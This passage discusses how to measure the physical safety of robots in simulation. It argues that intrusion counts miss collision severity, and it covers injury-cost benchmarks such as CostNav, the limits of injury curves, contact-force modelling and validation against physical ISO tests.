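A defender of safety zones can reply that they are meant as a precaution, not as a way to predict how badly someone would be hurt. A fence around a machine is useful even though it doesn't predict injuries. On this view, fewer intrusions are better, whatever the consequences might have been.

The reply works when the zone is large enough for the machine to stop before contact and the machine does stop. Protective separation distances in factories are based on this idea. If the safeguard prevents contact at any dangerous speed, there is no need to estimate the injury that contact would have caused. A 45 cm zone around a pedestrian is too small for the delivery robot to stop in time, let alone a car.

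Intrusion counts work reasonably well for comparing two policies on the same robot, at the same speeds and among similar people. Any collision would then be roughly as severe under either policy, so leaving out severity favours neither. The comparison still requires that intrusions predict collisions.

The reply that the zone is a precaution fails once speed or mass changes. Suppose an engineer raises the robot's speed from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s and improves its steering so that intrusions fall by half. If the same share of intrusions end in a collision, there will be half as many collisions, each with nine times the kinetic energy. Whether this means fewer injuries depends on the robot's shape and the people it hits.

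Robots can combine distance precautions with injury data. Kirschner and colleagues connected their program to the Safe Motion Unit, which calculates a safe speed from the arm's effective mass, the shape of the part that might make contact and injury measurements. Near a person, the arm moves at the lowest of three speeds: the speed its task calls for, the limit for avoiding startle and the limit for avoiding injury.

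### What a simulator could record instead

Simulators already hold much of the missing information. At each contact, a program could log the relative speed just before impact, the masses of both parties, which part of the machine struck which part of the body, and whether a wall or another obstacle trapped the person. For intrusions without contact, it could log the relative speed and the smallest gap. The three passes at 0.4 m would then look different in the results.

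Some of this requires better models of people. A simulation that represents a person as a disc can't show whether a robot hit the shin or the temple, so it needs a body with a height and separate parts. To include falls, it also needs a body that can lose its balance. The experimenter should also vary the age and size of the simulated people, because a simulation with only identical adults can't measure the risk to children.

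*CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for delivery robots, partly addresses this. It measures the change in speed at each simulated contact with a pedestrian, converts it into an expected injury cost and adds up the costs over the run. In the opening example, if the machine and person moved together after impact, the person's speed would change by 0.2 m/s in a collision with the slow robot, 0.7 m/s with the fast one and 4.8 m/s with the car. The costs come from US tables of road injuries, and the paper uses crash tests of machines weighing 60 to 133 kg to judge how well these figures apply to robots. In those tests, the risk was low at 1 to 1.5 m/s but greater at higher speeds and for vulnerable pedestrians. The number of simulated contacts is not calibrated against real deployments, so the total is more useful for comparing robots than for forecasting actual injury costs.

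Injury curves also have limits. For a vehicle of average height, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a 1.3% risk of serious injury even at a speed of zero, because it fits a smooth curve to crashes at 5 km/h and above. An experimenter who applied the formula to a slow delivery robot would predict serious injuries from contacts that could not cause them.

Simulated contact forces are harder to use. The force depends on the stiffness the designer assigns to the two surfaces, and designers often choose a value that keeps the calculation stable. In Behrens and colleagues' formula, a stiffness four times too high doubles the force, which could push a harmless bump above the pain limit. Short impacts also need very short time steps. Behrens and colleagues measured the force of their pendulum 10,000 times a second, but a simulator with 0.1-second steps could miss the peak.

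More detailed simulation is possible but expensive. Behrens and colleagues started a simulation to check how pressure spread around the rounded edges of their metal block. They found that meaningful results needed complex models and a lot of computation, and they ran out of budget.

For these reasons, simulated forces need to be checked against physical measurements. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) sets out test methods and specifies instruments for measuring the force and pressure of contact between people and robots. *ISO 10218-2* has an annex on validating applications that rely on force limits. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), researchers testing cleaning robots measured how the force of a collision changed over time.

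An experimenter could repeat such a test in simulation and adjust the contact model until the simulated force curve matches the measured one. The match would hold only for similar impacts. If the physical test ran at 0.3 m/s, the simple formula would predict five times the force at 1.5 m/s. The true force could be higher, because real tissue and padding stiffen as they compress. The physical tests therefore need to cover the speeds, surfaces and body parts that occur in the simulation.
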